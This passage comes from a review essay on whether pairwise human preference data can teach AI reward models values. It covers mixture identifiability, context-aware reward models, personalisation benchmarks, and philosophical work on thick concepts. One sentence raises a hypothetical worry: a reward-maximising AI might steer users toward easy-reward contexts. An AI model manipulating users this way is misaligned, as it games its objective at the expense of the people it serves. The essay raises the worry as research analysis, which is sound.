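Their proof is short. Suppose half the annotators value kindness over frankness, and the other half have exactly the opposite preferences. If the first group scores reply A higher than reply B by *d* points, the second scores it lower by *d* points, and the overall probability that A wins is

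$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every pair of replies, however strongly the groups feel. The data look exactly as they would if the annotators had no preferences and flipped coins, and adding more annotators would not change this.

One solution is to ask people to choose among three responses. Suppose one group scores three replies 2, 0 and −2, and a second group scores them −2, 0 and 2. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, each group chooses its favourite about 87% of the time and the middle reply about 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, the middle reply would be chosen a third of the time, so we can now tell from the choices that there are two groups. Drawing on an earlier result in econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three options per person is enough to recover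 the whole mix of preferences. The result assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough, and that what people are shown does not depend on their preferences. Splitting InstructGPT's rankings into separate pairs therefore probably discarded some of this information.

The practical gain so far is modest. In a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a set of models on either two-way or three-way choices. The best model in the set predicted the opposite personalities' preferences with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76% and 77%.

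Knowing which comparisons came from the same person also helps. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one annotator can reveal that annotator's preferences, but the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods cannot use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and that linking just two comparisons by each person is enough to estimate this variation.

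Asking the same person the same question twice gives different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair on which annotators split evenly. Half of them may firmly prefer each response, or everyone may be choosing at random. (They may also have wanted to abstain, which a forced choice hides.) Bare comparisons fit all of these explanations equally well. If the annotators repeat the judgement, however, then

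$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where *D*<sub>different</sub> is how often two different people disagree, *D*<sub>same</sub> is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people. In a firm even split, two people disagree half the time and nobody changes their mind, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and τ is 0.

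Asking annotators the same question repeatedly helps separate people with different tastes, but it is less useful when the same person imagines different users. An annotator who pictures a child on Monday and a poet on Thursday gives inconsistent answers for a good reason, but this method counts the inconsistency as noise. Even when annotators consistently disagree with each other, they could have different values or different habitual guesses about who writes poems about gardens. To tell which, developers need to know what the annotators were assuming.

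### Choosing a context, then judging within it

Pitis and colleagues use a two-step method to put those assumptions into the data. They first state a context, such as "the user is a child", and then compare the responses. They call a reward model "context-aware" if it takes the context as part of its input.

Pitis and colleagues motivate the method with Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements. A judgement is basic if it is meant to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic if some circumstance could change it. They think most comparisons ask for non-basic judgements. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug may need different answers, and advice about etiquette can be right in one country and wrong in another. They suggest that this is one reason two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons.

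Stating the context also lets developers decide how to combine judgements. Once they know the gentle reply suits the child and the blunt reply suits the poet, they can give each a different reply. If they don't know who is asking, they can choose the reply with the highest average value or give certain groups more weight, instead of defaulting to Borda count.

Pitis and colleagues justify the two steps by showing how errors in each contribute to the final error. Let Δ be the true difference in average value between two replies to a prompt *x*, and Δ<sub>z</sub> the difference in a particular context *z*. A hat marks the model's estimate. Then

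$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

The first sum measures the model's error in comparing the replies when it knows the context, averaged over users' actual contexts. The second measures its error in estimating the probability of each context, with more weight on contexts where the choice of reply matters more.

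In the first version of the poem example, the gentle reply is better by 10 for the child and worse by 100 for the poet. The true average difference is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the blunt reply is better on average. Suppose a model estimates both differences correctly but assigns a 95% probability to the user being a child. It calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and wrongly chooses the gentle reply. The error of 38.5 comes entirely from misjudging how likely the user is to be a child.

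The bound also shows that adding detail to the context moves the difficulty from comparing the replies to writing the context. With no stated context, the model has to do all the work when it compares the replies. At the other extreme, a context such as "the preferred response is the gentle one" makes the comparison trivial, but whoever writes it has to work out the answer first. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes and hope that useful contexts lie in between, where a short description settles many comparisons.

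### Can models judge within a stated context?

Pitis and colleagues built a preference-reversal dataset of more than 20,000 judgements to test whether models use context. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts. One response is better in the first context and the other is better in the second, so a model that ignores the context can get only half of the judgements right.

One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response emphasises nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second emphasises sales and supply chains. In one version of the dataset, the context is a criterion, such as including verified nutritional facts or considering the economic impact. In the other, it is a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition.

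Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as intended. With it, accuracy rose sharply:

| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model after context training | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

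The researchers trained the last model on about 34,000 examples, many from a separate part of the same dataset. The extra training also improved its score on a benchmark by other researchers, from 67.9% to 78.7%. A reward model can evidently learn to reverse its judgement when the context warrants it, as the two-step method requires.

However, these results come from synthetic data. GPT-4 Turbo generated the contexts and responses, and the researchers deliberately made the right answer obvious given the context. In a small check, people agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenarios. When the criterion is "considers the economic impact" and only one response mentions economics, choosing correctly requires little judgement about values. Deciding which of two condolence messages is kinder to a particular widow would be a harder test.

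A further experiment used votes by real people on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The voters had not recorded any context, so GPT-4 guessed one from the prompt and the two responses. With these guesses, the context-trained model's agreement with the votes rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. This may be because the prompt usually doesn't reveal what mattered to the voter, or because GPT-4 slipped the answer into its description of the context, which is the extreme case of the risk shown by the error bound. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

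Models also sometimes ignored the context they were given. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor responses higher because the task was to find bad examples. A model that followed it would mostly disagree with the original labels. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the Chatbot Arena votes 69.8% of the time, compared with 72.7% without the instruction. On another dataset, its agreement went from 88.3% to 86.5%. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction better, with agreement of 39% and 31% on the two datasets, as did the context-trained model, with 52% and 29%. The instruction was odd, and a model trained to reward good answers might be less responsive to it than to an ordinary fact about the user. Even so, adding a context to the data does not guarantee that the reward model will use it.

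### Inferring the context from a person's choices

Writing a context for every comparison would take a lot of work, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether one description of a user could serve as the context for many prompts. They also tested whether a model could write that description from the user's past choices.

One experiment used five invented users, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the preference-reversal dataset as each of them would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile of each user from some of that user's comparisons, and the context-trained reward model used the profile to predict the user's other choices. Averaged over the five users, accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 70% from eight and 76% from 32. Accuracy with the true profile was 80%, so the profile inferred from 32 comparisons gave most of the improvement.

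The results varied by user. For one user, accuracy rose from 31% with no profile to 76% with 32 comparisons, because the reward model's default assumptions were the opposite of that user's preferences. For another user, it rose only from 53% to 61%, and was just 67% even with the true profile. Real people are probably harder to describe than these invented users, whose preferences began as written profiles and whose choices came from the same model that later inferred those profiles.

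This experiment brings the second view closer to the first because it recovers the context from the comparisons themselves. But this works only if developers know which comparisons came from the same person, and isolated comparisons don't include that information.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a problem with a more direct approach, in which the reward model reads the user's past comparisons without turning them into a profile. They reversed the labels on those comparisons, so that every response the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The reversed labels describe someone with the opposite tastes, so the model's predictions should have changed. But 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

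The models did use the past comparisons. On one dataset, accuracy on the training examples was 97% with them and 48% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on clues such as which topics the user had asked about, rather than which responses the user had preferred. For example, a model might learn that people who ask about poetry like gentle feedback, and predict the same for a user who had always rejected it.

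Rewording the instructions did not help. Wang and colleagues instead used each past comparison to adjust a small part of the model's weights, in one direction for the chosen response and in the opposite direction for the rejected one. This raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

### Finding the relevant part of a long profile

Real assistants may know a lot about a user, most of it irrelevant to any one request. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could find the relevant information in *EVALUESTEER*. They built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or long. Each full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. Across 165,888 comparisons, the models chose between two responses to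 questions such as whether family is important.

The best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements, but no model reached 75% with the full profile. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly when it saw just the relevant information. This makes the first figure less impressive, but it also means that every question was answerable, so the drop of about 25 points shows how much the models struggled to pick out the relevant statements. The six models were small or built for speed, and stronger ones may search a long profile better.

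The models also gave too much weight to style. For example, a deeply religious user who wants brief answers might get a brief answer that dismisses religion. When one response matched the user's values and the other their preferred style, and the instructions didn't specify which should take priority, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured style when the researchers cut the value statements to four, the same number as the style statements.

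Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a similar difficulty with more realistic profiles. They used 2,830 questions that came with criteria for what each person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. On the personal criteria, human annotators gave the first set of responses more than 4.8 out of 5 and the second less than 1.5, but they rated both highly for general quality, with the second somewhat lower.

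In the main test by Ma and colleagues, the best reward model was right 75.94% of the time in its strongest category. That figure is weak evidence of how well models use context, because the test withheld all information about the user. A model could do better than chance by preferring the generally better response or by relying on tastes that most people share. Their results with context are more informative. Accuracy fell when they added ten relevant items from each user's history, mostly earlier questions and the stories behind them. When they trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and often passed the original level. With the correct criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect.

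These studies suggest that models make much better use of a short statement of what matters than of the raw material from which it could be inferred. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the context, the first of Pitis and colleagues' two steps.

### Someone has to know which context matters

Even a short, accurate statement about a user does not apply in every situation. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with pairs of situations, one where an assistant should act on a preference it remembers and one where it should not. In one example, the user likes pour-over coffee. Recommending pour-over makes sense in the first situation. In the second, the user can only get coffee from an urn, but the model advised skipping the urn coffee and going to another shop later.

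Eight models selected the right reply in both situations on 24% to 66% of pairs. When they had to write the replies themselves, they succeeded on only 4% to 18%. Their usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations. Every model did this on more than 70% of pairs, even among pairs where it had selected the right replies.

The preference for pour-over coffee doesn't settle which answer is better, because how much it matters depends on further context. Developers could add a rule that preferences give way when the options are limited, but that rule would have exceptions too, since someone with an allergy shouldn't drink whatever is available. In Sen's terms, stating a context makes a judgement basic only if the statement includes everything that could change the judgement, and nobody can list all of that in advance.

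For many requests this hardly matters, because a few facts settle most cases. Whether a medical question comes from a doctor, for example, usually determines how technical the answer should be. The two-step method works well when developers can name the fact that matters and somebody can supply it. Unlike bare comparisons, it requires annotators to notice their own assumptions. An annotator who assumed that a child wrote the garden poem may not think to record that.

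Some contexts are also hard to write down. If the right reply depends on how the assistant treats everyone else, a description of this user is not enough. A constitution can state a context that applies to every request, but its readers still have to interpret words such as "kind" and "respectful". An annotator could know that the user is a bereaved grandson who will read the poem at a funeral tomorrow and has asked for an honest opinion, and still not know whether it would be kind to mention the rhymes.

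## The case that preferences leave out the content of values

On the third view, to judge the next case as the annotator would, a learner needs not only facts about the situation but also information about what the annotator thinks kindness requires and why kindness outweighed frankness about the rhymes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this argument most fully. Their version draws on an older philosophical dispute about whether anyone could learn to use a word like "kind" without understanding why people care about kindness.

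### Where preferences come from

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people use the word "preference" for at least three things: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. An annotator might pick the gentler of two replies out of habit, enjoy reading it more, or conclude on reflection that it is the right one to send. The ordering is the same in each case, which is why they call preference a thin concept.

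They also argue that people construct preferences when they need them, rather than consulting a ready-made ranking of every option. People construct them from reasons such as "this would hurt him" or "this leaves out something he ought to know", which depend on thick concepts like kindness and honesty. Predicting what someone would prefer in a new case, in a way that person would endorse, therefore requires knowing what they built their earlier preferences from.

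A longer list of comparisons would not solve this by itself, because even a very long list gives little guidance about a choice that is not on it unless the learner assumes something about what made the listed options better. A reward model always makes some such assumption, because it scores any response it receives. The dispute is over whether that assumption matches the annotators' reasons.

One obvious repair is to treat each value as a feature, so that the model scores a reply for kindness, honesty and other values, then takes a weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but raise two objections. First, adding up the scores assumes that people can always trade one value against another, which they doubt. Second, the word "feature" suggests something a model can detect directly from a reply's wording, but applying an evaluative concept often takes a good deal of work.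 To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act made it easier. The same comment on the garden poem can help one writer and be useless to another.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

In place of a single score, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide.

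An annotator comparing the two replies to the grandson would first judge them on each relevant concept separately. They would judge kindness by imagining how the grandson would take each reply the night before the funeral, and honesty by checking what each reply leaves out. Suppose the gentle reply is kinder and the blunt one is more honest.

The annotator then has to commensurate these verdicts, or combine them into a ranking for this situation. Kindness may count for more because the funeral is tomorrow and there is no time to fix the rhymes, but honesty might count for more if the writer were a poet about to submit to a magazine. The model also allows for the annotator finding no way to rank the two replies. Finally, the annotator decides in line with whatever ranking there is, and a pairwise label records only this decision.

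Commensurating need not mean adding up points. People might give one value strict priority over another, or insist that one stays above a minimum and then look for the most of another. These procedures can agree on one pair of replies and disagree on the next. Suppose two annotators give three possible replies to the grandson the same marks out of ten:

| Reply | Kindness | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
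| Blunt | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Gentle | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Praise only | 10 | 4 | 14 |

One annotator adds the marks for kindness and honesty. The other rejects any reply with less than 5 for honesty and picks the kindest of the rest. Both choose the gentle reply over the blunt one, so their records are identical. If the language model later writes a reply that only praises the poem, the first annotator would prefer it to the gentle reply and the second would reject it. The annotators agree about how kind and how honest every reply is, so even a learner that understood both concepts perfectly could not tell from the first comparison how to rank the new reply.

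A second comparison, between the gentle reply and the one that only praises, would distinguish the two annotators. So the example shows that one comparison leaves out how an annotator combines values, but not that a well-chosen set of comparisons would.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the three stages as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI systems. They accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages. In principle, a learner could use the model to infer which evaluations and trade-offs produced someone's decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone provide too little information for this. They suggest taking the approximate meanings of evaluative words from a language model and using them in a more structured model of a person's reasoning. This puts them closer to the optimistic view than their criticisms imply, since both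 rely on concepts that language models have learned from text.

### Reasons that a ranking does not record

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single concepts to the connections between them. Its main subject is how AI systems and institutions such as markets and governments could together serve what people value. Tan Zhi-Xuan is a leading author of both papers, so they largely present the same position rather than support it independently.

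On this view, a ranking of options cannot show why someone holds a value. A person may value honesty because it enables trust, or look after their health to be there for their children, and a ranking shows neither reason. Rankings also mix values with everything else that influences a choice. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. When two groups disagree about free speech, a preference dataset records only their opposite rankings, as if they differed in taste. It leaves out each side's reasons, which the other could try to answer.

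A single ranking clearly omits the reason behind it, but many rankings together often provide evidence of that reason. An annotator who values honesty only because it enables trust should object less to a lie that nobody could ever discover, while one who values honesty for its own sake should object just as much. Including such lies in the comparisons could therefore distinguish the two annotators. Edelman and colleagues partly concede this, since they claim that preferences cannot encode justifications without an impractically large set of possible situations.

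Some differences in reasons never affect a choice. Two annotators who value honesty might agree about every possible reply, even though one thinks honesty is part of a good life and the other thinks God commands it. A model can ignore this difference if it only has to choose the right reply, but not if it has to explain the choice or if the religious annotator later loses their faith.

Edelman and colleagues instead propose a family of representations they call "thick models of value". These restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without specifying what people should say. A model might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, that it arise from dealing with real moral situations, or that it hold up across many people and circumstances. It might also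 require that people be able to explain how a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an error or omission.

Their most developed example, which some of the same researchers devised earlier, represents a value as an attentional policy, a list of what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. They illustrate it by asking how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A preference dataset would record which answer people chose, and an open question might collect slogans. In interviews, some people first favoured an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they said they were attending to things like whether the girl would have a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. That criterion could guide replies to many other people facing hard decisions, including people with no religion.

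For the garden poem, an annotator's policy might be to attend to whether the grandson can still act on a criticism before the funeral, and whether the reply treats the poem as something he made for someone he loved. A model could learn much more about the next case from this policy than from "gentle beats blunt." For example, the policy would support mentioning the rhymes if the funeral were a month away.

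But the format does not fully solve the problem that motivated it. It excludes criteria that matter only as a means, so it would drop honesty for someone who valued it only because it enables trust. If that person also valued honesty for itself, honesty would stay on the list, but the list still would not mention trust. Such connections between values have to come from elsewhere, such as the moral graph, a later step in which people judge which values are wiser to follow in a given situation.

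Edelman and colleagues describe one kind of connection between values that would be very useful here. When two values such as honesty and tact conflict, people can sometimes find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person they are talking to, that explains when each should take priority. A model that had learned this connection might infer from it why the grandson and the poet should get different replies, whereas a model trained only on the choices would have to infer this from examples. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

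### What researchers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how common it is to rely on preferences. They started from four influential papers on training models from human preferences, including those by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about its treatment of values.

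They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Most papers (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not specify whose values the model should follow. They classed the treatment of values as thin in 66% of the papers and thick in 3%.

These figures probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because the search started from four papers about learning from preferences and would mostly find more like them. The 3% figure is also uncertain, because pairs of annotators agreed on whether a paper was thin or thick only 52.8% of the time. The 82% figure is more reliable, since they agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 figures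 they list average about 70%.

The review is evidence about how researchers write. A team could train a model that handles the garden poem well without ever defining "values", and a careful definition doesn't guarantee a good model. But the review suggests that few researchers in this literature have checked whether preferences capture the values they care about, because that is hard to check without first saying what the values are.

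Smart and colleagues took their sense of "thick" largely from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts that explain what an action means to the people involved. Philosophers use "thick" to describe a kind of concept, and their arguments are more directly relevant to what a model can learn from examples.

### Thick concepts and new cases

Bernard Williams popularized the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He wrote that such concepts "seem to express a union of fact and value" (quoted in *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*). If you call a reply cruel, you describe it as something that could hurt somebody, and you also condemn it.

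Some philosophers think that thick concepts only appear to unite description and evaluation. On an analysis associated with Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare, to call something tactful is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, A, B and C, and to express approval of it because of them. If this is right, learning thick concepts from comparisons looks manageable, because the learner has to find A, B and C (perhaps soft wording and an absence of direct criticism) and give points for them.

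Holism of reasons makes that harder. In an example from Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but if you then discover that they stole it from the library, it may be no reason at all. A reward model can allow for such reversals, but a thousand comparisons in which people preferred soft wording do not guarantee that they will prefer it in the next one.

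John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that no list of descriptive qualities is enough to capture a thick concept such as kindness. Croom (2010) explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that if a thick concept has a separate descriptive part, people could master the concept without making the evaluation that goes with it. McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider who tries to do this, learning which acts a community calls kind without any idea of why its members care about kindness.

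The outsider might learn that it was kind to keep quiet about the rhymes, to tell a friend that her business plan would fail, to sit with someone in hospital and say nothing, and to turn down a job applicant quickly. These acts have little in common to someone who does not see why they are grouped together. Each example is also compatible with many ways of continuing. Wittgenstein, whose discussion of rules McDowell drew on, imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and believes he is continuing in the same way. McDowell concludes that the outsider would be lost in a new case. To predict what the community would call kind, the outsider would have to try to understand what its members see in kindness.

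McDowell requires understanding but not agreement. An atheist can learn to judge well what believers would find sacrilegious without thinking that anything is sacred, but has to know what it means to hold something sacred.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to arguments of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples, and then mostly agree about how to apply them to new ones. If the things we call right had nothing in common that a learner could detect, we could not explain this agreement. So there must be a pattern that people can pick up from finitely many cases, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down.

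A follower of McDowell can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could pick it out without evaluative understanding. On this account, the pattern is simply that the acts are kind, and an outsider misses it for the same reason that someone with no sense of humour cannot predict which jokes will get a laugh. But two acts cannot differ in kindness if they are alike in every other respect, and people learn about acts by seeing and hearing them. So people somehow get from ordinary information to judgements of kindness, and McDowell's argument does not rule out a machine doing the same.

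The reply by Jackson, Pettit and Smith helps the optimists less than it may seem to, because it concerns concepts that people learn from the full range of evidence available to them. A child who has been unkind is told, "Don't laugh at him, his dog has just died". The child sees the other boy's face, argues about the reason given, and is treated unkindly the following week. The reply shows that kindness can be learned from that kind of experience, but leaves open how much a learner could get from ten thousand comparisons that record only which of two responses was better.

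### From "not a value" to "poor evidence"

None of this shows that comparisons are poor evidence of values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Most of their paper is about the goal of training. They argue that a person's preferences are a bad target because they change over time, adapt to what is available and depend on other people's norms. Adding up many people's preferences brings further problems. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that would not settle whether the model should reproduce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have a general-purpose assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected.

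They have a related worry about context-dependent scores, such as those that Pitis and colleagues use. A system that tries to maximise its total reward across many conversations could gain by steering users towards contexts where reward is easy to get, for instance by persuading them to ask for simpler things. They think such scores may be adequate for systems with a limited scope. This objection, too, is to using the scores as a goal. They object much less to using preferences as evidence, because people build their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are informative about both and can serve as proxies for values.

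The argument that comparisons cannot teach values because preferences are not values needs a further premise. At least two accounts of the annotators' values must fit the comparisons about equally well but disagree about cases that matter, and the learner must have no other good grounds for choosing the right one.

Bayes' rule shows why each part is necessary. Suppose a learner is considering two explanations of why an annotator keeps preferring gentle replies to poems. On explanation *F*, the annotator wants to spare people's feelings. On explanation *R*, the annotator wants to give people criticism in a form they can use. After seeing a set of choices *D*, the learner's odds between them are

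$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(R)}$$

If both explanations predict the choices about poems equally well, the middle fraction is 1, so the odds stay the same however many poems the annotator judges. Suppose the annotator then compares a soft and a blunt reply to a business plan with a fatal flaw, and chooses the blunt one. If that choice has a probability of 80% under *R* and 20% under *F*, the odds shift by a factor of 4 towards *R*. Three independent choices like it would shift them by a factor of 64.

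Whether the learner finds the right explanation therefore depends on whether the data include comparisons that separate the explanations, and on how sensible the learner's starting odds are. Edelman and colleagues argue that because there are infinitely many possible comparisons, someone has to decide which few to ask about. To find out whether a person has integrity, you might ask about telling the truth when it would be kinder to lie, or keeping a promise under pressure. Only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. Edelman and colleagues conclude that developers who choose their questions well are relying on a theory of value and have given up on using preferences alone.

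This is a fair description of what good developers do, but it isn't an objection to using comparisons as data. Developers can use their understanding of integrity to choose the questions, and the answers can still be bare choices. A language model might also propose the questions. The argument is stronger against datasets built from whatever prompts users happened to send. These may contain very few cases where the rival explanations predict different choices, as with the responses about sustainability that Movva and colleagues examined.

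A learner needs the starting odds no matter how much behaviour it observes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations does not let a learner separate sensible accounts of a person's behaviour from perverse ones that fit equally well. One perverse account is that the person reliably does the opposite of what they want. People never take this seriously about each other because they already know a lot about human beings, but a learner that knew nothing would have no reason to dismiss it.

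Comparisons can mislead even when they fit only one explanation. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, summarises two standard reasons why preferences can be unreliable evidence of a person's well-being. The person may be misinformed, or may have adapted to constrained circumstances and stopped wanting what they cannot have. An annotator who wrongly believes that the poem's rhymes follow a traditional form might prefer the reply that leaves the rhymes alone, and a reward model would learn this as a preference for gentleness. A recorded reason would expose the mistake. This is a better argument for collecting reasons than the thinness of preferences, because further choices by the same annotator might never reveal the mistake.

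### What a learner trained on text brings to the comparisons

McDowell's outsider has descriptions of acts but no idea why anyone groups them together. A language model, by contrast, learns from text full of people's reasons for calling things kind or unkind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that language models appear to learn the roles words play in relation to one another, and may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. In 2024 they also thought language models were too limited in combining concepts to model people well without extra structure. Language models have improved so much since then that the evidence they cited for those limits is weak evidence about current models.

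Whether a language model understands the point of kindness is harder to say, but its ability to learn from comparisons depends only on whether it can extend the concept to new cases as competent people would. Some would argue that a system that has never been hurt or comforted cannot understand kindness, however well it uses the word. But if McDowell is right that nobody could extend the concept this way without understanding its point, then a model that does so reliably has whatever understanding the task requires. A model that did so without understanding the point would show that McDowell's claim is false, and the claim would then be no reason to doubt that comparisons can teach values. Either way, the question is an empirical one about how models judge unfamiliar cases.

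A reward model may not use a concept even when the language model has a good grasp of it. The third view is most convincing for failures like the low scores that some reward models gave to words for minority groups. In those cases, the language model probably had the right concept, but the annotators' choices did not single it out. A sentence of explanation from the annotators, such as "this insults Jewish people", might have singled it out.

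The argument is also convincing for cases where human usage is not yet settled. Suppose the grandson asks the assistant to reply to his poem in the voice of his dead grandmother. People have argued about white lies and flattery for centuries, but they have much less experience with requests like this. Some would call it kind to agree and others cruel, and to decide, they would have to think about what kindness is for. A model that had learned from text how people argue about such things could set out the considerations on each side. Annotators comparing two replies would show which one they preferred, but a developer would need their reasons to know whether the same preference should apply when a widow asks to talk to her husband.

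## Whether values that span many cases show up in answers about one case

A value can't be learned from comparisons if someone with quite different values would make the same choices. Flanigan and Si prove that this can happen with values about how benefits are shared. A person who cares a great deal about equality can give the same answers about single cases as a person who doesn't care about it at all, however many questions the two answer. The proof relies on an assumption about how people answer, and the result changes a good deal without it.

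### Priorities and background rules

Flanigan and Si suppose that a person judges complete decision rules by several priorities, each of which is one way of ranking them, such as by how many lives they save or how evenly they spread benefits. Priority *j* gives a rule *F* a score *u*<sub>j</sub>(*F*) and has a weight *ω*<sub>j</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. The rule's overall score is

$$U(F) = \sum_j \omega_j\, u_j(F)$$

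They use this total to measure how bad a learner's mistakes are. They do not claim that people always prefer the rule with the highest total, since a person's priorities may conflict in ways the person cannot resolve.

A pairwise comparison offers two outputs, *y* and *y′*, for a single case, *x*. Flanigan and Si call whatever rule the annotator assumes for all the other cases the background rule. If *F*<sub>x→y</sub> is the background rule *F* with its output in case *x* changed to *y*, then the advantage of *y* over *y′* on priority *j* is

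$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'})$$

A priority is perfectly separable if this gap is the same for every background rule. "Save the larger group" is perfectly separable because saving five people instead of one improves the rule by the same amount, whatever the rule does in other cases. A priority is inseparable if *y* is better under some background rules and *y′* is better under others.

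The annotator can give only one answer, so they have to combine the gaps from all the background rules, for example by taking the average or the largest. Flanigan and Si allow any method that meets two conditions. If every background rule gives the same gap, the result must be that gap. The result also must not depend on which background rule produced which gap, so likely and absurd backgrounds count equally.

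The paper's first theorem shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and neither indifference nor inner conflict ever stops the annotator from choosing. Given any Bradley–Terry score, we can rate a whole rule by adding up the scores of its outputs. Changing the output in one case changes only one term of the sum, so the resulting difference in ratings doesn't depend on the outputs in other cases. Conversely, if these differences never depend on the other outputs, a single score for each output can reproduce them all. The Bradley–Terry model and this special case predict the same answers and pick out the same best rule.

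### Two recipients and two goods

Suppose a rule has to give each of two equally valuable goods to either Alice or Bob. The four possible rules are AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter shows who gets the first good and the second letter shows who gets the second. Under an egalitarian priority, a rule's score depends on how much the person with less receives. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, AB and BA score 1, and AA and BB score 0.

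Now an annotator who holds this priority has to say who should get the first good. The answer depends on who gets the second.

| Who gets the second good | Score if Alice gets the first | Score if Bob gets the first | Gap in Alice's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Alice | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two of the four background rules give the second good to Bob and two give it to Alice, so the average gap is zero. Using the largest gap instead also produces a tie, because the strongest case for Alice is as strong as the strongest case for Bob. The same is true when the question is about the second good. An annotator who cared only about equality would therefore answer both questions at random.

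Flanigan and Si call a priority "perfectly inseparable" when its gaps split evenly in this way. They prove that adding such a priority to an annotator's other values can at most make the annotator's answers about single cases noisier. A learner cannot distinguish that noise from ordinary carelessness. The learner therefore cannot identify the priority's weight, because any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits the answers equally well. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, and even if the learner knows in advance that the annotator might care about equality.

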